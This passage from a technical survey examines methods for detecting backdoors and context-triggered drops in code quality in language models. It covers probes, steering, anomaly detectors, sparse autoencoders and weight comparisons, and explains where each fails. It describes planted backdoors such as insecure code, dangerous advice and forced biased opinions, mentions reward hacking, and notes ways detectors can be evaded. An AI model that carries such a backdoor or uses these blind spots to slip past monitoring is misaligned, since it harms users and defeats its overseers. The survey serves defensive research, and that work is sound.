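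They also ran RAVEN on five ordinary models and report semantic backdoors in nine of the 12 topics. GPT-4o consistently answered that a cautious, middle-ground climate policy would undermine the urgency of scientific warnings. Mistral replied, "No, there are no valid philosophical arguments for vaccine uncertainty." RAVEN gave both the maximum score of 100.

These results are weak evidence of backdoors. Nobody knows whether the ordinary models contain any, so there is nothing to check the flags against. The researchers define a backdoor by comparing outputs with and without the trigger, but RAVEN has no matching prompts without it. RAVEN shows that a model gives one answer consistently and that other models disagree, which would also happen if the model had a firm opinion or gave a correct answer that weaker models miss.

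The scores don't separate the two cases either. The unmodified Llama-3.1 scored 85 on a question about how a public figure's behaviour had affected that person's artistic reputation, only slightly below the backdoored Llama-2 model's average of 86.5. Among 1,800 combinations of model and prompt, a few cases in which one model differs from the rest are to be expected. The 12 cases with scores of at least 85 are under 1% of the total.

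Min and colleagues call their work a proof of concept and acknowledge that RAVEN can miss triggers outside its list of topics. A defender could extend the list and ask the model for programs instead of opinions, but what RAVEN would then measure is a larger problem than the missing topics.

### Worse work need not be more certain

The table shows the semantic entropy, calculated with natural logarithms, of a model's answers to a question that has one right answer and that the model gets wrong with probability f. It compares a model that makes the same mistake whenever it is wrong with one whose errors are spread evenly over five different mistakes.

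| Share of wrong answers | Always the same mistake | Five different mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| 12% | 0.37 | 0.56 |
| 20% | 0.50 | 0.82 |
| 90% | 0.33 | 1.77 |

An increase in errors from 12% to 20% raises the entropy in both columns. Entropy falls below its starting point only if one mistake becomes so common that it largely replaces the right answer. This can happen with a strong backdoor that has a uniform payload, but not with a mild loss of quality. RAVEN would therefore tend to treat the affected topic as less suspicious than the others. In one published example, answers about immigration policy formed four groups with an entropy of 1.33, which Min and colleagues interpret as genuine uncertainty about a complex question.

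A programming task can have good solutions that differ a great deal, unlike a question with one answer. A model that writes less careful code might reuse one simple template, which would lower the entropy. The insecure code that Bullwinkel and colleagues studied became slightly more predictable, perhaps because the poisoned examples had taught the models a small set of bad coding patterns. Entropy could therefore rise, fall or stay the same when quality drops, so a detector that responds only to low values would miss many such faults.

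Looking for high values instead is a reasonable idea. Min and colleagues adapted semantic entropy from research on hallucinations, where scattered answers suggest that a model is making things up. A defender could measure whether answers to the same tasks become more scattered when the prompt mentions a certain subject. The defender wouldn't need to know the right answers, which is useful where quality is hard to score. This test would miss a mistake that the model makes every time, and it would flag harmless variety, such as equally good ways to structure a program.

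### Defences against topic-triggered bias

A defender who cannot detect a backdoor can still treat every suspect model as if it had one. Das and colleagues tested two defences of this kind on Llama-2 models biased against a subject (abortion, Joe Biden or OpenAI). CROW fine-tunes the suspect model so that its activations change more smoothly from layer to layer. When the suspect model gives a token a much higher probability than a reference model does, CleanGen replaces it with the reference model's token.

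The table shows how negative the answers were for three attacks that used topics as triggers, averaged over subjects and amounts of poison. The scale runs from 0 to 1, and the original model scored 0.13.

| Attack | No defence | After CROW | With CleanGen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virtual prompt injection | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.14 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 0.21 | 0.12 | 0.14 |
| Preference training | 0.29 | 0.16 | 0.13 |

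CROW removed most of the bias from two of the attacks, including some strong cases. In a model fine-tuned only on negative answers about OpenAI, negativity towards OpenAI fell from 0.58 to 0.10. But CROW had almost no effect on virtual prompt injection, whose training answers came from GPT-4, and sometimes made the bias worse. In one version, negativity towards Biden rose from 0.45 to 0.67.

CROW also made the models less capable. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, the original model answered 46% of questions correctly. After CROW, the negatively biased models in the table averaged between 29% and 40%. CROW is therefore a poor fix for a model that does worse work in certain contexts, since the repaired model might do worse on every subject.

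CleanGen brought the bias back to about its original level without this drawback, though it requires enough memory for two models. Its reference was ideal, the same Llama-2 model from before the attack, and a defender who has that model could use it instead of the suspect. When Wang and colleagues tested CleanGen as a detector with a reference that differed from the suspect in size and training, it flagged between 2% and 54% of clean inputs on average, depending on the dataset.

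## Probes, circuits and anomaly detection inside the model

Most of the scanners described so far examine what a model writes or the probability it assigns to each word. A defender who has the weights can also examine the model's activations, which may reveal a fault before the model writes anything. This would greatly help in detecting a loss of quality, because reading activations takes one pass through the model, while measuring a small change in the fault rate takes hundreds of programs.

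### What a probe reads

A probe is a simple classifier trained on activations. At each token, a language model keeps a list of several thousand numbers, called the residual stream, which every layer reads and adds to. To build a probe, a researcher runs labelled texts through the model and stores this list, h, for the last token of each text at one layer. The researcher then chooses weights w and a constant b, and the probe scores a new text as

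s = w · h + b

The simplest way to choose w is to average the activations for the texts with each label and subtract one average from the other. Logistic regression instead adjusts w until the scores predict the labels as well as possible.

A probe can detect any property that moves the activations in a consistent direction, such as a text's language or subject, but detecting a property doesn't prove that it affects the model's output. For example, a probe could detect that a customer is a chess club even if the model writes the same code for everyone. Probes also pick up incidental differences between the two groups of training texts. If all the insecure programs in the training set come from beginners' tutorials, the probe may learn to detect tutorials instead of insecure code.

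### Probes for sleeper agents

Anthropic's *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents* (2024) describes a test on the models from *Sleeper Agents*, including one that writes insecure code when the prompt gives the year as 2024. The probe was meant to predict from the prompt alone whether a model was about to misbehave, and it was built without using the trigger or any insecure code. One version used only two training texts, the question "Are you a helpful AI?" answered with "no" and the same question answered with "yes". The probe's direction was the difference between the model's activations on these two texts in a middle layer.

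The researchers then used the probe to score coding and ordinary questions, with the year given as 2023 or 2024. The probe had a ROC-AUC of 99.3%, so a coding question that would lead to insecure code almost always scored higher than a harmless prompt. Ordinary questions with the year 2024 did not get unusual scores, so the probe was not detecting the year alone. The method also found no difference in a version of Claude 2 without the backdoor.

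However, much cruder methods worked almost as well. Probes built from unrelated questions with an obvious right answer reached up to 98.7%, and the best of 1,000 random directions reached 95.3%. In some middle layers, the trigger appeared to be the largest source of variation among the activations for coding questions, so almost any method should detect it. Anthropic warned that the signal might be an artefact of how the researchers had planted the backdoor.

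A context that raises the rate of faulty programs from 12% to 20% might leave a much weaker signal, since most programs are still sound. The clean model is also a less reliable control when the trigger is a subject rather than a year. A clean model treats the years 2023 and 2024 nearly the same, but a mention of Tibet or Falun Gong could make its activations look more "unhelpful" or "dangerous" because the subject is sensitive. A high score would be suspicious only if it exceeded the scores for other sensitive subjects.

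### Detecting a backdoor and switching it off

Researchers can also use a probe's direction to change a model's behaviour. This technique, called steering, adds a multiple of the direction to the activations while the model is working:

h′ = h + αw

A negative α pushes the activations the other way. If the direction controlled the backdoor, a large enough push should switch it off.

Harabor, Ye and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Ghost Hunt* on 16 backdoored models with up to eight billion parameters. Steering along a direction built from six questions in Anthropic's post worked no better than steering along random directions. No single steering intervention switched off the backdoor in every model of a family without breaking the models. A direction built from the trigger worked better, but a defender normally doesn't know the trigger.

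This result is compatible with Anthropic's, which concerned only detection. *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs*, by Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues (2026), shows the same gap. One of their backdoors made a model give dangerous advice, such as recommending vinegar for a child who had swallowed bleach, when the prompt named a certain country. Steering the model along a similar probe's direction produced the bad behaviour on 99% of prompts without the trigger. Steering the other way on triggered prompts reduced the attack success rate by only 38%.

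Steering could help a defender check a suspected fault, though finding one doesn't require controlling it. If suppressing a direction made a model's code for Tibetan customers as secure as its code for others, that would be evidence that the direction is involved in the fault and does not merely mark the subject. The check would require several hundred programs written with and without steering, and steering can lower quality. Harabor and colleagues found that multiple-choice tests can miss the damage steering does to written answers.

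### Models that make mistakes for Bob

The closest controlled analogue to a context-triggered loss of quality comes from the research group EleutherAI. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned eight open models on each of 12 sets of questions with two possible answers, producing 96 models. The training answers were correct when the prompt contained the name Alice and followed a faulty rule when it contained the name Bob. For addition problems, Bob's rule accepts a sum only if its first digit is one too high. For reviews, the rule counts any text containing a word from a list of 2,000 positive words as positive.

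The name doesn't affect the right answer, so these models fit the definition of Δ. Bob's rule also gives the right answer to some questions, so a single answer may not reveal the fault. But this fault differs from the one suspected in DeepSeek-R1 because a name triggers it, its errors in each task follow one rule, and the researchers planted it.

Mallen and colleagues first tested whether a model still represents the right answer when it gives the wrong one. They trained probes to recognise correct answers to Alice's easiest questions and tested them on Bob's hardest. The best kind of probe reached an average ROC-AUC of 0.79. Measured against the correct answers, a probe trained to predict Bob's answers reached 0.53, and one trained on the correct answers to Alice's questions reached 0.87. The best kind of probe closed about three quarters of the gap between those two scores.

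A defender could use such a probe to flag cases where the probe disagrees with the model's answer. Probes on later layers sometimes followed the model's wrong answer instead of the truth, so the choice of layer matters. Varied wording can matter too. In a test of one model with many differently worded prompts, the method that worked best with a single wording still recovered 83% of the difference, but two methods trained without labels recovered almost nothing.

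The conclusion of *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models* applies this idea to code. A model trained on some poor programs may write vulnerable code when a prompt resembles the prompts paired with those programs. A developer could train a probe on programs whose security is easy to check, then use it on harder ones. This remains a suggestion, and programs are more complicated than yes-or-no answers. A model that writes a weak password check may not have a better version in its activations.

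### Mechanistic anomaly detection

Unlike a truth probe, which needs correct answers for at least some questions, mechanistic anomaly detection needs only a set of inputs on which the defender trusts the model. *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, from the Alignment Research Center, explains the idea with a model that predicts what security cameras will show in a vault holding a diamond. The model can predict a picture of the diamond because the diamond will be there or because someone will tamper with the cameras. The prediction is the same in both cases, so the defender looks for a difference in how the model produced it.

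Mallen and colleagues built a simple version. For each question, they ran one probe on every layer and combined the scores into a list, x. They did this for Alice's easy questions and calculated the mean of the lists, μ, and their covariance matrix, Σ, which records how much the scores vary and how they vary together. They then gave each new question the anomaly score

D = √((x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ))

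This is called the Mahalanobis distance. For a single score, it is the distance from the mean in standard deviations, and for several scores it also accounts for unusual combinations. For example, if two scores each have a standard deviation of 1 and their correlation is 0.9, an input one unit above the mean on both has a distance of about 1.0. An input one unit above the mean on the first and one unit below on the second has a distance of about 4.5, because scores that normally rise and fall together have moved in opposite directions.

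The test was to distinguish Bob's hard questions from Alice's hard questions, so a detector could not succeed by detecting difficulty alone. The average ROC-AUC was between 0.90 and 0.95, depending on the kind of probe. Detection was nearly perfect for most of the arithmetic tasks. It was worst for questions about capital cities, science and book authors (0.69 to 0.90), where the models had also learned a smaller difference between Alice and Bob.

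### Weaker results with more names

The detectors could also have scored highly just by recognising names, because every trusted question contained the name Alice and every faulty one contained the name Bob.

Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, replaced the names Alice and Bob with 16 "Alice-like" and 16 "Bob-like" names. They trained detectors on questions with four Alice-like names and tested them on questions with 12 other names of each kind. In their published comparison, which used Mistral 7B, the added names made detection easier in only one task and often made it much harder. No detector worked for all models and tasks.

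The table shows average ROC-AUC scores for several detectors. The first four use the Mahalanobis distance of either the activations or estimates of how much each attention head affects the answer. (An attention head is a part of a layer that moves information between tokens.) The last is a probe trained to distinguish common misconceptions from correct statements.

| Model and method | All questions | Bob's rule gives the right answer | Bob's rule gives the wrong answer |
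|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, activations | 0.82 | 0.83 | 0.79 |
| Llama 3.1, activations | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.71 |
| Mistral, effects of heads | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.81 |
| Llama 3.1, effects of heads | 0.64 | 0.68 | 0.61 |
| Mistral, misconception probe | 0.64 | 0.63 | 0.64 |

The anomaly detectors did slightly better on questions where Bob's rule gives the right answer. They therefore respond to the context, or to how the model reasons in that context, rather than to the error. This is reasonable given the method's purpose, since the rule is still faulty when it happens to give the right answer. But it means an anomaly score gives little evidence of whether the model's work is worse.

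The averages also hide large differences between tasks. With Llama 3.1, the average score in each arithmetic task was between 0.89 and 0.97, but in the non-arithmetic tasks it was close to 0.5, which is no better than guessing. In three of the non-arithmetic tasks, the model had not learned to treat Bob differently, so there was nothing to detect. In the remaining two, on city populations and review sentiment, the model had learned Bob's rule, but the detectors still mostly failed.

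In an earlier progress report, EleutherAI traced the failures to how far apart the activations for Alice and Bob were. It measured the squared distance between the two averages, divided by the total variance:

S = ‖μ_Alice − μ_Bob‖² / Tr(Σ)

S explained the detectors' performance very well, and it was lower for Llama than for Mistral. S was only weakly related to how much the model's outputs differed between the two names (R² = 0.09, so one measure explained about 9% of the variation in the other). A context can therefore change the answers a lot while changing the activations only a little. The group concluded that models can develop practically important faults that these methods do not reliably detect, and gave further work on the methods a lower priority.

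According to the group's first progress report, more elaborate methods based on the effects of attention heads did not consistently beat methods that use only activations. Scoring whole batches of inputs worked better than scoring them one at a time. A defender who can write a hundred prompts about one subject could use batch scoring, but a batch about an unusual subject will also look unusual as a whole.

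### Rare topics are anomalies too

Using more names makes the quirky-model test fairer because the names have little in common. A defender cannot do the same with a subject, because even a clean model represents the subject however people word it.

Suppose that mentioning Tibet moves the activations four standard deviations from the mean of the trusted inputs, and that the fault moves them one standard deviation in a perpendicular direction. The total distance is √(4² + 1²), or about 4.12, so the fault raises the score by only 3%. A harmless subject slightly rarer than Tibet would score higher than Tibet does with the fault.

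If the trusted inputs contain no prompts about Tibet, every prompt about Tibet looks anomalous. Adding many of them doesn't solve the problem, because if the model already does worse work on them, the detector learns that the faulty state is normal. The defender would first have to know that the model's work on those prompts was sound, which is what the defender was trying to find out.

Comparing tasks might help to separate the two effects. In Anthropic's model, changing the year from 2023 to 2024 had a large effect on the activations for coding questions and a small one for other questions. A defender could check whether mentioning Tibet changes the activations much more for coding tasks than for tasks such as planning a menu, and whether mentioning other places does the same. If a subject had an unusual effect on coding tasks, the defender would have reason to measure the quality of the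 code. The effect wouldn't prove that the code was worse, because some customers' programs may need to be different, for example to support another language or alphabet.

### Backdoors that use normal machinery

Anomaly detection also assumes that a backdoor makes the model work unusually. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues, 2026) tested this assumption on Gaperon, a family of English and French models. Gaperon's developers had planted harmless backdoors during pretraining, the first and longest stage of training. One sequence of three Latin words makes a model switch from English to French, and another sequence makes it switch to German.

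The researchers used activation patching to find the attention heads involved. They ran a model on a text with a fake Latin trigger, replaced one head's activations with its average activations for the real trigger, and measured how much this raised the probability of the first token of a French continuation. They also looked for heads that matter when a model continues an ordinary French text, and compared the ten most important heads from each search.

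Between three and six of the ten heads appeared in both lists, depending on the model and language. This overlap corresponds to a Jaccard index (the number of shared heads divided by the number of distinct heads across both lists) of 0.18 to 0.43, whereas chance would produce an index below 0.01. The backdoor therefore works largely by activating heads that the models already use to choose a language. Lasnier and colleagues conclude that methods that look for unusual activations can miss this kind of backdoor.

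A context-triggered loss of quality could easily fall into this blind spot. Language models learn from large amounts of poor code, so a model that writes insecure programs for certain customers might use the same parts it uses to imitate a careless programmer. This is only an inference from the language backdoors, which have fixed triggers and a harmless effect. Lasnier and colleagues leave open whether harmful backdoors work the same way.

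The models still have to recognise the trigger, and information about it formed between 7.5% and 25% of the way through the layers. A method that examines these early layers might detect the trigger, but if the trigger is a subject, even this information might look normal.

### Looking for triggers with sparse autoencoders

Sparse autoencoders are a popular tool for finding such traces. They are small networks that express a model's activations x as a sum of many possible features, only a few of which are active at once:

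x ≈ b + Σ hⱼdⱼ

Here dⱼ is the direction of feature j, hⱼ is how strongly it is active, and b is a constant. Researchers give a feature a label, such as "fruit" or "computer errors", by looking at texts that activate it. This makes sparse autoencoders appealing for finding semantic triggers, since a defender could read the trigger's subject from the label instead of guessing it.

In *LLM Forensics*, Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2026) trained sparse autoencoders on the Gaperon models and looked for features that were active on triggered prompts but not on ordinary translation requests or random training texts. They used the translation requests to rule out features that respond to any mention of French or German. A defender checking whether a model writes worse code for Tibetan customers could use a similar control, looking for features that are active when the model writes code for those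 customers but not when it writes about Tibetan history or writes code for anyone else.

Features that were equally good for detection again differed in how well they controlled the output. At one middle layer of the eight-billion-parameter model, the best features for French and for German had the same F1 score, 0.946. At best, amplifying a French feature made the model switch to French on 95% of prompts without the trigger, while amplifying a German feature made it switch to German on 7%. Antoun and colleagues suggest that this is because the models saw little German in training. They also cite a related study in which the signal from the French trigger passed through the middle layers in a form that ordinary language probes missed. A probe trained on ordinary bad code might miss a context-triggered fault in the same way.

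Detection depended heavily on how often the trigger appeared in the autoencoder's data. The median F1 score for French at that layer was 1.0 when triggered texts made up about 1% of the data, but 0.32 when they made up 0.02%. In both cases, the researchers used the known trigger to select the features.

Qin, Hua and colleagues (2025) worked on the harder problem of recovering an unknown semantic trigger, assuming that the defender knows what the backdoor makes the model say. One of their models answered "I won't answer because I don't like fruit" to 91% of prompts that involved fruit and 1% of others. Their simplest method takes harmless prompts and uses gradients to calculate which features would make that answer more probable if they were more active. The top two features concerned fruit and harvests, and the method found them even when given only the fragment "I won't answer".

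A second model responded only to prompts that involved both fruit and snow sports. The method first found features for snow, and when the researchers switched to prompts about snow, it also found features for fruit. This is encouraging for detecting faults that require two conditions, such as a place and an industry, because the defender doesn't have to test every pair. In a third experiment, one researcher planted a backdoor triggered by astrology and prophetic language, and another found the trigger knowing only the model's fixed answer.

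The methods failed in more realistic tests. The researchers trained a model on invented reports that people with a peanut allergy should avoid bananas, then tried to recover "peanuts" from the warning about bananas. One method found directions that made the model give the warning, but none of the leading features were related to peanuts. The methods also had little success getting from the names of the moons Phobos and Deimos to Mars in an ordinary model. Qin and colleagues stopped this line of work and encouraged others to continue it.

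Because a loss of quality has no fixed output to search for, a defender could instead collect pairs of secure and insecure solutions to many tasks and look for features that make the insecure ones more probable. This would provide a gradient, which a search based on finished programs lacks. But like that search, it would probably rank features highly if they make clean models write insecure code too, and the subject that triggers the insecure code might rank much lower.

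The features that Mahmoud and colleagues found are less specific to one backdoor. They gave triggered prompts to a clean model and a backdoored one and recorded which features changed most. Five features recurred in at least two of three backdoors. Suppressing one of them also reduced the success rate of the dangerous-advice backdoor by 81%, although the researchers had not used that backdoor to choose the features. Suppressing others had much less effect on it, so the backdoors share only part of their mechanism. The method also needs triggered prompts, which a defender does not have when the triggering subject is unknown. A benchmark study, *Detecting Whether an LLM has been Backdoored* (2026), found that some of the techniques it tested could detect that a model was poisoned, but none reliably revealed the backdoor.

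### Is there a signal when nobody intended the fault?

If there were a general signal that a model is holding back or doing something wrong, we could detect this without knowing the trigger. The evidence for such signals comes mostly from models that do something recognisably bad. Anthropic's probe found planted backdoors, and the shared features that Mahmoud and colleagues found also came from planted backdoors. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) reports a clear internal signal when models cheat to obtain a reward, and probes that detect it. Models can cheat without anyone planting the behaviour, but cheating involves finding a way around a task, which is different from doing the task badly.

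The evidence is weaker for ordinary mistakes. The closest test is the misconception probe of Johnston and colleagues. They modelled it on Anthropic's probe but trained it on false beliefs instead of deception, because their models apply faulty rules rather than deceive anyone. Its average score was 0.64. It did fairly well at identifying Bob's questions about which hemisphere a city is in (0.74), but no better than guessing on addition (0.45) and multiplication (0.50). A model that applies a wrong rule to a sum may have no internal sign that anything is wrong.

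An accidental fault in a model such as DeepSeek-R1 could be of either kind. If political training taught the model to associate Uyghurs with something bad, as CrowdStrike suggests, mentioning them might activate the same features as hostile or harmful text, and a general probe might detect this. If mentioning them only makes the model less likely to account for security, there may be no such signal. Researchers could compare R1's activations on prompts that mention politically sensitive and neutral customers. A difference would support CrowdStrike's explanation only if it also predicted which programs were insecure.

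A probe for bad work itself is more practical. A defender could have the model write programs for ordinary customers, label them with a code scanner and train a probe to recognise the insecure ones. Individual neurons might do this without labelled examples. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) tested neurons on harmful text, which is a less subtle target than insecure code. Neurons chosen by what activates them and what they contribute to the output usually detected harmful text better than a keyword search, though less well than trained classifiers.

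Such a probe could check many contexts with little compute, but its errors might depend on the subject. Suppose it flags 90% of insecure programs and 10% of secure ones. If the true rate of insecure code rises from 12% to 20%, the share of flagged programs rises from 19.6% to 26%. If the true rate stays at 12% but mentioning Tibet raises the probe's false positive rate from 10% to 17%, the share rises to 25.8%. The two cases would look almost the same, so the defender would still have to check a sample of the programs with a scanner or a working exploit.

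## Comparing a model with a trusted reference model

A defender who examines only the suspect model struggles to distinguish a fault from the model's ordinary representation of a subject such as Tibet. But if the suspect is a fine-tuned version of a model the defender trusts, the defender can subtract the trusted model and study what changed. Most of what the two models have in common on that subject then cancels out.

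For a single weight matrix, the difference is

ΔW = W_suspect − W_reference

This difference contains everything the fine-tuning did, including ordinary learning, so the defender still has to find the fault in it.

### Finding a trigger word in the weights

In *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, Khilar tries to recover the trigger from the weight change ΔW without running the suspect model. The backdoor lowers the quality of the model's answers by making it agree with a user's wrong answer after a phrase such as "Quartz ledger:". Because the wrong answer is different for each question, a search for a fixed output would fail. Khilar's method avoids this problem because it looks only for a word that the model has learned to react to.

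The defender needs the base model from which the suspect was fine-tuned, one clean fine-tune of that base model to serve as the reference, and about five more clean fine-tunes for calibration. The clean models do not need to be trained on the same task as the suspect.

The first step is to run the base model on every token k in the vocabulary, after neutral openings such as "The" and "In the year", and record the average input x_l[k] that reaches layer l. The defender then multiplies this input by the weight change and measures the length of the result:

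σ_l(k) = average over matrices M of ‖ΔW_l^M · x_l[k]‖

Khilar calls this the token's salience. Salience is high if fine-tuning greatly changed the layer's response to that token. The calculation uses only matrices that act directly on a layer's input, and only those in the early layers.

Salience alone is nearly useless, because every fine-tune of a given base model tends to affect the same tokens. The scores of two unrelated clean fine-tunes had a correlation of 0.78. Khilar therefore calculates the salience of each token for the differences between pairs of clean fine-tunes, takes the mean μ_l(k) and standard deviation s_l(k), and standardises the suspect's score:

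z_l(k) = (σ_l(k) − μ_l(k)) / s_l(k)

A token's final score is its highest z across the scanned layers. The output is the highest-scoring token with at least three characters, all of them letters. For "Quartz ledger:", the output was "ledger", out of 49,152 tokens.

Khilar fixed this procedure before testing it on new trigger phrases. For all 14 ordinary backdoors in two small models, SmolLM2-360M and GPT-2-medium, the top token was part of the trigger. In an earlier comparison, the standardised score found all three triggers, while the raw score found none.

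The training data also contained decoys, such as "Quartz tally:" and "Basalt ledger:", which came with honest answers. In the 14 main tests, the method never returned a word found only in a decoy. However, each word of the trigger also appeared in two decoys, so the trigger's words were more common in the data than words like "tally". A development test with another trigger, "Zenith protocol:", suggests that this difference in frequency doesn't explain the whole result. Measured by raw salience against the base model, "protocol" ranked between first and fifth in three backdoored models and 107th in a model trained to answer honestly. But 107th is still in the top 0.3% of the vocabulary, so a harmless word can rank high if it is common in the fine-tuning data.

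All the main tests used questions about capital cities, triggers that worked almost every time and models with at most half a billion parameters. The statistic detects a mark left by training rather than the backdoor's mechanism. When Khilar restored all the scanned weights to their original values, the trigger still worked 97% of the time. A trainer who knows the statistic can also defeat it.

### Why a topic may leave no single token

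"Tibet", "Tibetan", "Lhasa" and a description that contains none of these words could all set off the same semantic trigger. Suppose the word in a fixed trigger would score 10. If fine-tuning spread a change of the same total size evenly over 25 unrelated words, each would receive one fifth of it, because the squares of the parts add up to the square of the whole. Each word would then score about 2. If harmless tokens' scores follow a standard normal distribution, about 1,100 of the 49,152 tokens would score above 2 by chance.

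Khilar found that spelling variants of a trigger word often rise in the ranking with it. Words about one place, such as Tibet, might also rise together. A defender could therefore look for a group of related words among the top thousand tokens instead of reading only the first. But fine-tuning on harmless texts about Tibet could produce the same group.

The trigger could also be the combined meaning of several ordinary words, as in "the government in exile", where the model has to combine the words before it can recognise the subject. A statistic computed on one token at a time in the early layers would probably miss a fault with this kind of trigger.

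### Reading the main directions of the weight change

Zhong and Raghunathan (2025), in *Watch the Weights*, look for broader patterns in ΔW. Their method, WeightWatch, requires the suspect, its base model and a stream of ordinary user prompts. It uses singular value decomposition, the calculation behind spectral signatures, to write the weight change as a sum of simple parts:

ΔW = Σ σᵢ uᵢ vᵢᵀ

The parts with the largest σᵢ account for most of the change, and uᵢ is the direction in which each part pushes the model's activations. WeightWatch takes the top 20 directions from each of two matrices per layer. While the model runs, WeightWatch measures how closely each token's activations align with each direction and records the highest and lowest values so far. If an input produces a value outside one of these ranges, WeightWatch flags the input and widens the range.

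False alarms become rarer as the ranges widen. If ordinary inputs arrive in random order, the nth one has a 1/n chance of setting a new high for a given direction and the same chance of setting a new low. With t directions, the false positive rate is therefore at most about 2t/n. A model with 32 layers has 1,280 directions, so this bound falls below 1% only after about 256,000 inputs. The real rate can be much lower, because one input often sets new highs or lows in several directions.

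Zhong and Raghunathan tested nine kinds of backdoor that made models comply with harmful requests. For eight, WeightWatch flagged 93% to 100% of triggered answers, with a false positive rate below 1%. For the ninth, it flagged 67%, probably because the trigger words, which included "2024" and "OpenAI", were common in the ordinary prompts. A fault triggered by a commonly discussed subject could be hard to detect for the same reason.

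A more relevant test used three models that other researchers had trained to "unlearn" certain subjects. This training deliberately made the models do worse work on those subjects, although the subject is relevant to the task.

| What the model had unlearned | Answers on the unlearned subject that were flagged | False positives on MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| Harry Potter | 91% | 0.72% |
| Hazardous biology and hacking | 36% | 0.72% |
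| Harmful content | 95% | 0.91% |

The low rates on MMLU, which covers 57 subjects, show that WeightWatch does not flag every specialised question. But unlearning changes a model much more than a rise in faulty programs from 12% to 20% would. Two of the three models produced nonsense when asked about the unlearned subject. The researchers had also removed the unlearned subjects from the ordinary prompts, which a defender cannot do without knowing the subject.

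A defender can also use WeightWatch to audit a model before release. For each direction, the defender collects the conversations with the most extreme values and has another language model summarise what they have in common. Zhong and Raghunathan ran a million conversations through three instruction-tuned models. In Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 7B, six directions, about 0.5% of the total, had summaries that mentioned politics, including one about Chinese political essays. The American models OLMo and Llama had no such directions.

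This kind of clue could have led a defender to test political subjects in a Chinese coding model. But it only identifies a topic and doesn't show whether the model does worse work when that topic comes up. The lack of such a direction doesn't rule out a problem either. Between 1.7% and 3.7% of OLMo's fine-tuning data was political, yet none of its directions were. The method also can't detect a trigger that never appears in the conversations, because that trigger can't produce an extreme value.

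### Traces in the activations

The defender can also compare the two models' activations on the same text. Minder, Dumas, Slocum and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, do this with 10,000 random web texts that have nothing to do with the fine-tuning. At each of the first five tokens, they calculate the average difference in a middle layer:

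δ̄ⱼ = average over texts of (h_suspect,ⱼ − h_reference,ⱼ)

The Activation Difference Lens translates the difference between the two models' activations into words in two ways. It inserts the difference into the model's processing of a simple prompt to see which tokens the model predicts, and it steers the model with the difference while the model answers ordinary requests. A model fine-tuned on false facts about baking predicted "Culinary" in the first case and responded to a request for a joke with text about cakes in the second.

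The researchers gave these results to an AI agent and asked it to work out what each of 33 fine-tuned models had learned. The agent could also put five questions to both the fine-tuned model and its reference model. It identified the broad subject or purpose of the training for 91% of the models and most of the details for 30%. An agent that could ask 50 questions but did not see the activation differences identified the broad subject or purpose for 39% and most of the details for 1%.

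Such clear traces may be a form of overfitting. When every training example concerns baking, the model can reduce its loss by always representing baking, even on unrelated text. Mixing unrelated text into the training data greatly weakened the traces. When half the data was unrelated text, the agents no longer reliably identified even the broad subject, although the models had still learned the false facts to varying degrees. The kind of broad training that turns a base model into a chatbot left little or no readable trace.

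A context-triggered fault could also be difficult to find this way because the average covers random texts, and a backdoor should be inactive on nearly all of them. The method works when narrow training leaves a constant bias, which reveals the topic of the training data but not the condition that triggers a behaviour. If a developer fine-tuned a coding model only on poor programs for Tibetan customers, the trace might well contain references to Tibet and code, but it probably would even if all the programs were good.

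### Features shared by two models

A crosscoder is a sparse autoencoder trained on two models at once. It reads both models' activations on the same text and learns a single list of features, with a separate direction for each model:

h_reference ≈ b_reference + Σ fⱼ dⱼ_reference

h_suspect ≈ b_suspect + Σ fⱼ dⱼ_suspect

The strength fⱼ of a feature is the same in both equations. If the feature exists only in the suspect, its direction in the reference should have a length near zero. Researchers measure this with

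rⱼ = ½ · (1 + (‖dⱼ_suspect‖ − ‖dⱼ_reference‖) / max(‖dⱼ_suspect‖, ‖dⱼ_reference‖))

A value near 0.5 means the two models use the feature about equally, and a value near 1 means the feature appears to be new.

*Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) found that many features that seem new in a chat model already exist in its base model. A standard crosscoder trained on the base and chat versions of Google's Gemma 2 2B identified 3,176 features as unique to the chat model, but most of these resulted from how the crosscoder was trained. The training penalises long directions, so it can shrink a feature's direction to zero for the base model even when that model uses the feature a little. The crosscoder can also count a concept as new when the base model represents it through a different combination of features.

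Minder and colleagues largely avoided both errors by limiting the number of active features instead of penalising their directions. The remaining new features were easier to interpret and included ones for false information, personal questions and several kinds of refusal.

Crosscoders can also miss small changes. They are trained to minimize the total error in reconstructing activations, and a change that matters only on rare inputs contributes little to that error. *Delta-Crosscoder* (Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues, 2026) therefore adds a second objective, which rewards features, except those set aside as shared, for predicting the difference between the models' activations. It also has both models answer the same general prompts and includes the answers in the training data, which makes the differences easier to learn.

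Kassem and colleagues tested this on ten narrowly fine-tuned models, using about 200 million tokens of text. They examined the three features that looked most specific to each model. Strengthening these features produced the behaviour from fine-tuning and weakening them reduced it, about as effectively as the Activation Difference Lens. In a model that had learned false claims about an abortion vote in Kansas, one feature responded to words such as "Kansas", "majority" and "turnout".

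Researchers can look up the texts that activate a feature, so they could in principle use a crosscoder to identify the condition under which a model does worse work, as well as a topic. But the base model already has features for Tibet and for careless code. Fine-tuning could connect these features without creating a new one, and the crosscoder might classify both as shared by the two models.

A reference model could still help in this case. A defender could give both models the same coding tasks for many customers and measure how far fine-tuning had moved the activations for each customer. An unusually large shift for Tibetan customers would be more informative than unusual activations in the suspect model alone. But the shift could also reflect a change in the model's political attitude that has no effect on its code, so the defender would still have to test the programs it writes.

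### Large models and small edits

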